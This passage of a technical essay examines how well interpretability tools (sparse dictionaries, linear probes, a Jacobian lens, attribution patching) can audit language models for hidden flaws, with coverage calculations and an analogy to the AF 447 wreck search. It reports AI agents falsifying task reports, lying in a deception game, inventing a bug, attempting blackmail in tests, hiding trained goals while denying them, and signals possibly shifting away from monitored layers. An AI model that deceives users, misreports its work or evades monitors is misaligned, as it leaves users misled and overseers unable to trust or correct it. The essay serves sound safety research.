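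Using Gemma Scope, the team examined features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". These stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. The team also turned more than 100 deception-related features from Goodfire's dictionary up and down in Llama 3.3 70B, but steering with them never stopped the model from lying about its faction. Steering with a banana feature did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for an ordinary topic.

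The labels may be the main problem. If a feature activates on stories about betrayal, a language model will label it "betrayal", even if the feature tracks the subject of a text and has nothing to do with the model's own honesty. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview had the opposite problem, because its deception features also activated when the model was only reading about deception. The lie might also depend on many features, so that changing one would have little effect.

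DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They ran between 2 and 30 trials per model and lost some of their records when a hosting service closed. In their main prompt, they also told the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. A model's lie in a game whose rules reward lying may work differently from a lie to its developer.

In a separate experiment, they gave a 70B Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared all the dictionary's features, ignoring the labels. The cases where the model made the trade were visibly separate from those where it refused. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the features that differed most in the 8B version of the analysis were for quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code, as one would expect if some responses contained an order for shares. Making an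 illegal trade is also different from lying.

### Would a meaningless dictionary score as well?

Researchers commonly judge a dictionary by whether its features are easy to describe. A language model writes a description of each feature, and a test then measures how well someone can use that description to tell which words activated the feature.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained dictionaries on the results. Although the randomized models had learned nothing, in many settings their dictionaries scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap narrowed as model size increased, up to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that used the trained model but gave each word a new random vector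 every time it appeared.

That last result suggests that a random network preserves many of the regularities already in language. If the word "cat" always enters the network as the same vector, a dictionary can learn a feature for "cat" even if the network does nothing useful with it.

But the features themselves differed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore show that a good average score for describability is no evidence of anything deeper, but they don't show that dictionaries find only trivial features in real models.

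Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the real model and randomised part of the dictionary. In two versions, they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest as usual. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The table gives their main comparison.

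| Measure | Fully trained dictionary | Restricted dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These restricted dictionaries are less random than they sound. The version that matched trained dictionaries on interpretability, and came within about 6% of them on variance explained, was the one whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start:

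direction = 0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (something learned)

Vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so two random directions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. A similarity of 0.6 therefore leaves room to learn a great deal. The result is stronger evidence that the benchmarks are easy than that trained features are arbitrary.

Their test on artificial data is more worrying for auditors, because the researchers knew the right answer. They built each activation by adding an average of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200, some common and some very rare. They trained four types of dictionary, all with exactly the right number of features. The dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. A hidden flaw that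 rarely activates would be among the rare directions that the dictionaries mostly missed. Real activations may be easier or harder to take apart than these, and nobody has a real model's true list of features to compare against.

Neither study rules out that particular features are meaningful. Researchers can test a feature directly, as Kissane and colleagues did when they removed the chat dictionary's refusal feature and refusals fell. Such a test would be more convincing if it also tried the best feature from a restricted dictionary, given how well those dictionaries did at targeted edits.

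### Do small models do what auditors fear?

Even a perfect dictionary can't help researchers study a behaviour that the model doesn't have. For example, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. When the models had to answer with a letter, the 1B model scored 25%, the 7B model 26% and the 70B model 68%. The 7B model's score rose to 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers instead. It could identify some correct answers but couldn't match them to their letters, so it had no working mechanism for this matching that researchers could find.

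The team thought that small models failed partly because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, not only because of their size. By 2026, other researchers were studying the same ability in Llama 3 models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. Newer models may easily do things that older models of the same size couldn't, so results about which sizes show a behaviour go out of date.

There is less evidence about the behaviours auditors care about. In the Secret Agenda game, the smallest models, such as Qwen3-0.6B, often couldn't play because they were confused about their role. Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing about how to get elected while hiding its side. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 lied in every trial, but Grok 3 lied in only two of ten, so lying doesn't simply increase with model size. DeLeeuw and colleagues say they have too few trials to establish a trend. On evaluation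 awareness, Nayan and colleagues found that models with 2 billion parameters or fewer recognise tests at close to chance.

Models of around 8 billion parameters, several of which have dictionaries for every layer, seem able to lie when given instructions or incentives to do so. Gemma 3 270M and 1B, the only two Gemma 3 models with cross-layer transcoders, are much less promising for studying evaluation awareness. Researchers can deliberately train a flaw into a small model, but a large model that developed the same flaw by itself might implement it differently.

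### Do findings carry over to larger models?

The most encouraging evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which searched for circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. To complete a sentence with the right name, models of very different sizes used much the same algorithm and the same types of attention head. But the particular heads changed even during a single model's training, and larger models used more components.

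Studying a small model can suggest what kind of head to look for in a large one, but not where to find it. Tigges and colleagues also chose four tasks simple enough for small models, and nearly all the models ended up equally good at them. Circuits for tasks that only the largest models can do may develop less consistently. The team also left the 6.9B and 12B models out of the circuit search to save compute.

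Lieberum and colleagues applied the standard methods directly to the 70B Chinchilla model without trouble, and found that 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the correct letter. Some of these heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it to the output. The researchers found it harder to explain how those heads choose the right letter. A simple account, in which the heads track each option's position in the list, worked on ordinary questions but only partly when random letters replaced A, B, C and D. So the methods work on a large model, but the resulting explanation may hold only for the prompts studied.

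Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small model's. Suppose s is the list of importance scores for the 528 heads and MLP blocks in a 1B Llama model. They learned a matrix W such that

predicted scores for the larger model = s W

and then checked how much of the larger model's performance survived when it kept only the components with the highest predicted scores. For a 3B Llama model, predictions for tasks that W had not seen in training averaged 0.44 over six tasks. A direct search of the 3B model with a standard method averaged 0.38, and a random matrix 0.25.

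W also learns from the larger model, which may partly explain the odd result that a prediction from another model beat a direct search. Training adjusts W until the components it picks reproduce the larger model's behaviour. When Shao and colleagues scrambled the small model's scores, the result on one set of science questions was still 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the real scores. On most other tasks, scrambling lowered the result to the random level or close to it, so the small model does contribute something. The method did worse when the two models differed more in size, and much worse on Qwen2.5 models. It also requires running experiments on the larger model, which outsiders can't do with Claude or Gemini.

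Findings may be harder to transfer between model families than between model sizes. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared three models of about 1 billion parameters and found that they used different circuits for the same tasks. If that holds for models of 70 billion parameters and more, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4. The paper expresses hope that regularities still exist within a class of models, such as those that split their MLP blocks into experts.

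It is unclear whether any of this gets better or worse with model size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found a trade-off in models of up to 4 billion parameters between how consistent circuits are across examples of a task and how distinct they are from circuits for other tasks. The paper does not settle whether the trade-off would persist in a larger model with room for a separate, stable circuit for each task.

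### Reading Gemini's transcripts with another model

Researchers who can't obtain a commercial model's activations sometimes feed its transcripts through an open model and read the open model's activations instead. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this with transcripts from Google's Gemini.

AgentDecept is a benchmark of everyday office and shopping tasks in simulated apps. Each of its 477 tasks puts the agent under some pressure, such as a broken tool or a message from a person in authority, but leaves it able to report honestly. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. The agent wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Gemini 3.1 Pro misled users in 25% of the runs that the judge could decide, Gemini 3.8 Flash in 16%, and Claude Opus 5 in none of 472.

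The method for detecting these cases had four steps:

1. Another language model compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and labelled it as honest or as one of three kinds of deception. The commonest was falsification, an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
2. The researchers replayed the whole transcript through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and recorded its activations at layer 27 on the agent's words.
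3. They trained a linear probe for each kind of deception, adding synthetic dialogues because real examples of concealment and evasive wording were scarce.
4. Each transcript received the highest score that any of its tokens reached.

On real Gemini transcripts, the falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979. Its usefulness depended heavily on how many false alarms the researchers would accept.

| False alarms allowed per neutral turn | Falsification caught | All three kinds caught |
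|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 17.9% (7 of 39) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 35.9% (14 of 39) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |

With so few positive cases, each one moves the falsification rate by almost three percentage points.

The false-alarm rate is also per turn, and runs in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms struck each turn independently, a 2% rate would flag about 28% of honest transcripts of that length. The real figure was probably much lower. Assuming that the AUROC compares whole transcripts, a probe that catches 56.8% of the lies at this threshold can flag at most

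(1 − 0.979) / (1 − 0.568) ≈ 5%

of the honest ones, because anything higher would have pulled the AUROC below 0.979. The false alarms must then have clustered in a few transcripts. Even so, a company that checked a million honest transcripts a day could have up to 50,000 to review, while missing two lies in every five.

GLM's activations depend only on the text researchers give it. If Gemini wrote the same transcript twice, once by honest mistake and once to mislead, the probe on GLM would give both the same score. The probe also couldn't detect a hidden goal that left no mark on the text. Replaying a transcript through GLM is therefore closer to having a skilled reader check it than to a white-box audit of Gemini.

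AgentDecept suits this method because its definition of deception doesn't involve intent. The judge looks for a mismatch between the report and the record, and both are in the transcript. The probe learns to reproduce those judgements, including the mistaken ones. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the nine agents under test, as the judge.

A stand-in model can still be worth using. Smith and colleagues suggested that a model with good dictionaries can help find flaws in data meant for another model, since the data are what matters. Once trained, a probe on a small open model might also be a cheaper way to screen transcripts than asking a large model to judge every one.

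Circuits can differ between models of the same size, so any researchers who hope that models trained on similar text might process a lie in similar ways have reason for doubt. Only Google can check, and it could train the same probe on Gemini's own activations for the same transcripts to find out what is lost by using another model's activations instead.

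## How much does a clean result at one location prove?

Suppose an auditor reads one location in the right model, with a tool that works well there, and finds nothing wrong. How reassuring this is depends on how much of the model's computation leaves a trace there. If nearly everything important passes through the middle of the residual stream, a clean result there is very reassuring.

### The case for reading one place

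The usual argument for reading the residual stream comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries results between layers. Suppose an attention head in layer 10 detects a dangerous request, and an MLP block in layer 45 acts on this at the same token. The head has to write its result into the stream, and the result has to stay there until layer 45 reads it. An auditor who reads the stream at that token anywhere between the two layers could see the result without inspecting the head.

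The result also stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that some layers write features into small subspaces of the stream that later layers read.

The best recent evidence for reading in the middle, instead of near the end where more has accumulated, is an Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Its tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at layer n would affect the stream at the final layer, at the same token and later ones. The estimate is an average over a thousand prompts:

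Jₙ = average of ∂h_final / ∂hₙ

Multiplying an activation by this matrix and then by the model's final scoring matrix gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word corresponds to a direction, and the researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of an activation that a few of these directions can account for.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists had meaningful content from a relative depth of about 0.38 to about 0.92. They often included words found in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, describes asking the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in the list partway through the model, and replacing its direction with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. In another test, replacing "France" with "China"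 changed the answers to questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Four computations apparently used the same copy of the country, which is the favorable case for an auditor limited to one reading.

The method also revealed things auditors care about. In a test that gives the model a chance to blackmail an executive, the lists from early in the prompt included "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like these, the share of responses that openly mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180. The lists also included "reward" and "bias" for a model deliberately trained to exploit reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for one deliberately trained to write malicious code.

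Anthropic's usual reading depth of two thirds is well inside this band, but so is one half. Neither these results nor the probe sweeps give a reason to prefer one depth over the other.

### What one reading can miss

If layer 10 adds a direction to the residual stream and layer 30 subtracts it, a reading at layer 53 will not show it, even though any layer in between could have used it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such clean-up. Some neurons write almost the opposite of what they read, and some heads attend mainly to their own token and seem to erase part of the information there.

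Elhage and colleagues suspect the reason is a shortage of space in the residual stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 blocks have already written to the stream, so about 100 neurons have contributed for every dimension, and as many later neurons read from it. Elhage and colleagues expected such crowded activations to be unusually hard to interpret, so they preferred to trace the connections between layers instead of studying the stream directly. They did not present the stream's role as a shared channel as evidence that one reading is enough.

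A reading can also be taken at too early a layer. In one experiment, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lists moved from "arithmetic" in the earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones. Someone who read only the layer where "nine" appeared would have seen a step in the calculation but not its result. Reading at a later layer does not reliably solve this. Verbalizers at two thirds depth missed the planted reward-model flaw that others had found near the midpoint.

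The information may also be at another token. Attention heads can fetch it from any earlier position, so the model doesn't need to carry everything forward. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far appeared among the top 25 at any given comma, even when the researchers pooled all the layers in the band. At a single layer, only one or two did. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model failed to find a bug and decided to invent one. "Panic" appeared at the comma where it changed course, and "fake" appeared on the verb "add". A reading at the end of the user's prompt would have missed both because they appeared later.

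Some computation doesn't pass through the J-space. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model identified it as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Information about the language must have reached that computation by a route the replacement didn't affect.

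This is a limit of the tool more than of the location, since a probe for language might well have worked in the same layers. But *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* warns that a misbehaviour the model has practised enough might bypass the J-space in the same way, and does not call monitoring the J-space sufficient. The paper also leaves open whether the first third of the model lacks such content or the lens can't read it there. Reading the stream also leaves out the attention weights, on which refusal in Llama-2 depended.

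### Strong features and faint ones

Even if a signal is present at the right layer and token, it may be faint. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report two facts about a list of 32 binary numbers:

easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is the value of one number in the list. The hard feature is 1 if one or three of four other numbers are switched on, and 0 otherwise. The remaining 27 numbers are noise. After training, the network got both features right every time on new examples.

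The researchers then measured how much of the variation in activations they could predict from each feature at the layer just before the output. Both features do the same job there, since each determines one answer. As *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, even though the network used both equally well.

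This happens partly because networks learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the representation. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The other cause is that networks can compute a hard feature in several ways that don't reduce to one another, so its signal spreads over more directions.

This matters because many common analyses treat variance as a measure of importance. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. This network's activations, plotted along the top two directions, formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with little sign of the hard one. Another method compares networks by checking whether they place the same pairs of inputs close together. By that measure, a network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature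 and very different from one trained only on the hard feature.

Dictionaries and verbalizers probably have the same weakness, because researchers train both to reconstruct activations accurately. A dictionary would miss half the variance if it left out the easy feature, but only a twentieth if it left out the hard one.

A linear probe should do better here if the auditor thinks to look for the hard feature, because the network's last step is also a linear classifier and reads that feature from this layer. Ignoring variance altogether isn't a solution, because the network needs only two dimensions for its two answers, and the hard feature would be difficult to find among all the directions that affect nothing.

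Lampinen and colleagues think causal tests only partly fix this, because researchers usually pick what to intervene on with the same biased tools. A strong intervention on one feature can also hide another's contribution, leading researchers to conclude they have found the only mechanism when they have found one of several.

The experiment used a toy network, but the researchers found similar biases in transformers and image networks, although some combinations of architecture, training method and task weakened or reversed them. The J-space results suggest that variance is a poor guide to importance in Claude as well, since the J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in an activation. In one test, the J-space researchers split the directions for various concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part had a median of only 6 to 7% of the variance,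 but swapping concepts along it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swaps of the same strength along the outside part. The researchers found the inside part because their lens picks out directions that affect the output, however little variance they account for.

Lampinen and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it. The intermediate results and the answer are all encrypted, and only someone with the key can read them. The hard feature in the toy network, by contrast, was faint but readable. An auditor may therefore be unable to read a result even at a location it has to pass through. Nobody has shown that language models do anything like this, and Lampinen and colleagues note that such encryption is too slow for many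 practical uses. The need for efficiency may well push trained networks towards simpler formats.

They warn of a "streetlight effect" in which a whole field studies the features that give strong signals and neglects others that may matter to behaviour. They were writing mainly for neuroscientists, but the warning applies to audits too. This effect is separate from the one that leads researchers to favour certain layers, because an auditor could read every layer of a model and still notice only the most prominent features in each.

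### Putting a number on a clean audit

Let p be the chance, before the audit, that the model has a problem, and let c be the coverage, the chance that the audit would detect the problem if there is one. For an audit of one location,

c = s × d

where s is the share of the risk that would leave a readable trace at that location, and d is the chance that the auditor's tool would pick up such a trace. People who trust the shared channel are in effect saying that s is close to 1 for a well-chosen location.

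Imagine 1,000 models, of which 200 have a problem, so p = 0.2. Half the risk sits at the inspected location, and the tool there detects 80% of what it should, so c = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The audit catches 80 of the 200 bad models and passes the other 120, along with the 800 good ones. Of the 920 models that pass, 120 have a problem, or 13%. In general,

chance that a problem remains = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

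This assumes that good models always pass, or at least that auditors clear up any false alarms.

| Share of risk at the inspected location | Detection rate there | Coverage | Chance that a problem remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.08 | 18.7% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.40 | 13.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 11.1% |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.72 | 6.5% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 0.90 | 2.4% |

If nine tenths of the risk is at the inspected location, a clean result from the same tool lowers the chance of a remaining problem to about 7%. The figure changes only because of where problems tend to be, which the auditor usually doesn't know.

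Coverage can never exceed the share of the risk at the inspected location. When that share is one half, replacing the 80% tool with a perfect one lowers the remaining chance of a problem only from 13% to 11%. Using the 80% tool on the other half as well would lower it to under 5%. A clean result also makes it more likely that any remaining problem is somewhere else. Of the 120 bad models that passed in the first example, 20 have their problem at the inspected location and 100 have it elsewhere.

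### A wreck in an area already searched

The detection rate is just as uncertain as the share of the risk, and the search for Air France Flight 447 shows what can happen when an estimate of it is too optimistic. The plane crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ships listened for the beacons on its two flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. Sonar searches later that year and in 2010 also failed.

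The French investigators then asked a team of search analysts for a map of where the wreck was likely to be. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes their method. The analysts gave each possible position a probability, multiplied it by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there, and rescaled the results to add up to 1. The coverage formula is the same calculation with one more "position" for the case where there is no problem to find, so no search can succeed.

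Stone and colleagues estimated a 77% chance that the ships would have heard the beacons of a wreck near their path. They capped the sensors' detection rate at 90% because manufacturers' and operators' figures had tended to be optimistic in past searches. They also gave each of the two beacons an 80% chance of surviving the crash. The chance of hearing at least one was 92% if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only 72% if they always survived or failed together. The team weighted the second case three times as heavily as the first, which gave 77%.

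Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after a week of searching, in an area the ships had already covered. Investigators recovered one of the beacons, which gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, points out that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had assumed it couldn't be in the area they had covered. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, confirms that the ships had covered the spot and says they would very likely have heard working beacons.

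An auditor's detection rate will usually come from models with planted problems, which may be easier to audit than models that developed a flaw on their own. Stone and colleagues had a similar doubt about the first six days of the air search, and allowed a 70% chance that those six days had been ineffective for reasons they didn't know. Suppose an auditor allows a smaller chance, 30%, that the tool doesn't work at all on natural flaws. The 80% detection rate then falls to 56%. In the favourable case, where nine tenths of the risk is at the inspected location, the chance of a remaining problem rises from about 7% to 11%.

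The beacons are also a reason to be cautious about combining readings. Two dictionaries trained on the same text at neighbouring layers may lack the same feature for the same reason. If they do, a clean result from both is only slightly stronger evidence than a clean result from one.

### When it makes sense to search under the light

None of this makes it foolish to start with the cheap locations. Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, describes the standard version of the problem, in which someone has hidden an object in one of several boxes. The boxes take different times to search, and a search may miss the object even in the right box. David Blackwell and, independently, another researcher named Black solved it in the 1960s. To find the object in the least time on average, always search next the box with the highest value of

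(probability that the object is there) × (detection rate) / (time to search)

updating the probabilities after every failure. In the joke about the keys, the light under the lamppost raises the detection rate and shortens the search. But the drunk knows he dropped the keys in the park, so the probability is zero and so is the whole product.

Now take an auditor with two options. The numbers are invented, and the shares assume that there is a problem to find.

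| Location | Share of risk | Detection rate | Weeks needed | Chance of finding the problem per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the residual stream, published dictionary | 25% | 80% | 1 | 20% |
| Everywhere else, with new tools | 75% | 40% | 6 | 5% |

The auditor should begin with the published dictionary, even though the problem is three times as likely to be elsewhere. If that search comes back clean, the auditor should search the rest of the model next. A second search of the dictionary, with the same chance of detecting a problem there, would find it only 4% of the time, because the first search would usually have caught it already. The rule also assumes that searches are independent, but running the same dictionary on the same transcripts again would give the same result, so in practice a second search would be even less useful.

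A published dictionary saves time, so it can move a location to the top of an auditor's list without making a problem there any more likely. An auditor with little time may therefore be sensible to read one of Google's four favoured depths in a Gemma model. The streetlight effect becomes a mistake when auditors consider only the time a search takes and ignore the other two terms, or when they keep searching an easy location after finding nothing there.

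But an auditor can follow the rule and still have little evidence that the model is safe, because the time available may be far too short. In the example, the best possible one-week audit has a coverage of 25% × 80% = 20%. If the model had a 20% chance of a problem beforehand, a clean result lowers that chance to just under 17%. Using all seven weeks raises coverage to 50%, but a clean result still leaves an 11% chance of a problem.

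The shares of risk may also depend on where auditors look. Lidbetter considers a hider who knows how long each box takes to search and how often a search there fails. A natural strategy for this hider is to choose each box with a probability proportional to

(time to search) / (detection rate)

which makes every box an equally good place for the searcher to start. It isn't always the best strategy when detection rates differ, but it puts most of the probability on the boxes that are slow or difficult to search. Language models raise a similar concern, because training pressure on a known reading point could move the signal elsewhere. With the hider's strategy in the two-location example, the share of risk in the middle of the residual stream would fall from 25% to about 8%, and a clean one-week audit would lower the chance of a problem only from 20% to 19%.

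## How can an audit cover more of the model, and at what price?

The least compute-intensive way to widen an audit is to read more of the activations that one run of the model already produces. Linear probes at all 240 locations of the 80-layer example need only 39 gigabytes of activations, and applying the probes takes very little arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that probing every layer of Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running a separate 4B model as a classifier. The estimate assumes 46 layers and the model has 62, but even with all 62, probing takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. In the paper's tests on requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, probes that read fewer layers did worse.

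### Probes on every layer

An auditor could flag a conversation whenever any of the 240 probes does, but this produces far too many false alarms. If each probe wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations and their errors are independent, 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰ ≈ 91% of honest conversations will set off at least one probe. Real errors overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 1%.

Averaging the probes' scores avoids this. Suppose k layers are equally good and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the two groups' average scores, divided by the spread within each group. Averaging multiplies it by

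1 / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

The factor is 5.7 for 32 layers with independent errors, but if the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.8, it stays below 1.12 however many layers the auditor adds.

*HalluTracer* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging over all layers with using the best single layer, chosen using training data. Across six models and three sets of true and false statements, averaging had a higher AUROC in all 18 cases, by 0.006 to 0.052. The table gives the average over the six models.

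| Statements | Best single layer | All layers, plain average | All layers, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval2 | 0.813 | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| TrueFalse | 0.967 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| HELM | 0.844 | 0.885 | 0.883 |

The signal-to-noise ratio rose by 11% on average, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.8 in the formula. The real correlation is probably lower, because most layers were weaker than the best one. Either way, neighbouring locations overlap heavily but not completely.

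Averaging also means the auditor doesn't have to choose a layer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best layer for two of the three sets was usually layer 19, but for HELM the layer chosen using the training data was different in each of five rounds. Learning how much weight to give each layer didn't help, and with a sixteenth of the training data it did worse than the plain average in every case. However, Guo and colleagues read the best attention head in each layer, and a single layer of the residual stream might have done better against the average.

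*HalluTracer* tests whether a statement is true, which is different from testing whether a model is lying. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and tested them on AI agents with secret instructions to pursue a second task alongside the user's. All the probes used six layers, at relative depths from 0.3 to 0.9. The simplest design averaged a linear probe from each layer, and two others read the six layers jointly. On Kimi K3, a very large open model, the averaged probes scored 0.89 and both joint designs scored 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other. The joint designs also read many more tokens, which may account for some of the gap. Because every design used six layers, the comparison doesn't measure the gain over using one.

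Some of their tests involved lies that nobody could detect from the transcript. The team trained a 27B Qwen model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny having this goal. A joint probe separated these false denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. But across eight models with hidden goals, the probe did only about as well as asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 0.908 for the joint probe and 0.913 for this much simpler method.

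The cloud-company model also shows that probing more layers can't make up for using the wrong prompts. Its training confined the hidden goal to enterprise customers. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the probe flagged only 2% of the model's denials, perhaps because the model doesn't represent the goal in that mode. An audit that used only free-tier prompts would have missed the goal at every layer.

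Adding layers doesn't always improve a probe. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probed for signs that an agent had encountered hostile instructions hidden in the material it read. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956. The joined probe has three times as many weights to fit, and there was little left to gain because single layers already scored between 0.948 and 0.972.

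Auditors who want to examine only one layer can choose it by comparing layers, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did across all 32 layers with a very fast kind of probe. They should choose the layer using different data from the data they use to report results, though using the same data may inflate the results only slightly. In *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), reporting the best of twelve layers inflated average accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019.

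### Screening every component with attribution patching

Probes show where information is present. A researcher can find which components use it by patching them one at a time, but exact patching needs a separate run for each location. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,088 locations per token, so a 20-token prompt would take 21,760 runs.

Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once. Let m be a score for the behaviour, such as the model's preference for refusing. Let h be the activation at some location on the original prompt, and h′ the activation there on a contrasting prompt. The exact effect of patching is

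m(with h′ in place of h) − m(with h)

With everything else in the run fixed, m depends only on h. For a small change, the effect is roughly the slope times the size of the step, summed over all the numbers in the vector:

effect ≈ (h′ − h) · ∂m/∂h

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses, gives the slope ∂m/∂h at every location. The whole screen therefore takes one run on each prompt plus one backward pass, about as much computation as four runs.

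The estimate fails when the slope changes between the two activations. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first has a score 5 points higher. Softmax gives the first position a weight of 0.993, and the slope there is only 0.0066. If patching lowers that position's score by 10 points, its weight falls by 0.987, but the estimated fall is 10 × 0.0066 = 0.066. The screen would rank a decisive head as nearly irrelevant. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points between the two activations gives an estimate of 0.99, but takes about five times as much compute.

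This kind of error is a problem for auditors because heads that attend firmly to one token are the kind that mattered for refusal in Llama-2. False positives are less of a problem, since exact patching of the top few dozen components will expose them.

Steering experiments give another reason for caution. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Two vectors that each worked for one task could also steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so ordinary activations may not have these effects. But a method that extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change would get such cases wrong.

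The best evidence on how well these methods locate components comes from *MIB*, the 2025 benchmark whose choice of models included GPT-2 small. It keeps only the components that a method ranks highest, replaces the rest with their values on a contrasting prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

f = (m(kept components) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing kept))

If the whole model scores 5, the empty one 1 and the kept components 4, then f is 0.75. The benchmark repeats this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and takes the area under the curve, so a method can't win by picking a convenient cut-off. It also includes a model with a known circuit, so researchers can check the ranking against that circuit.

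Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to switch off did best. But the tests covered only four tasks (name completion, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question), and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. Attribution patching also needs a behaviour to score and a prompt that brings it out. An auditor can use it to explain a flaw they have already seen, or to find which components drive refusals, but not to search for a hidden goal that no test prompt has triggered.

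### Reading the neurons

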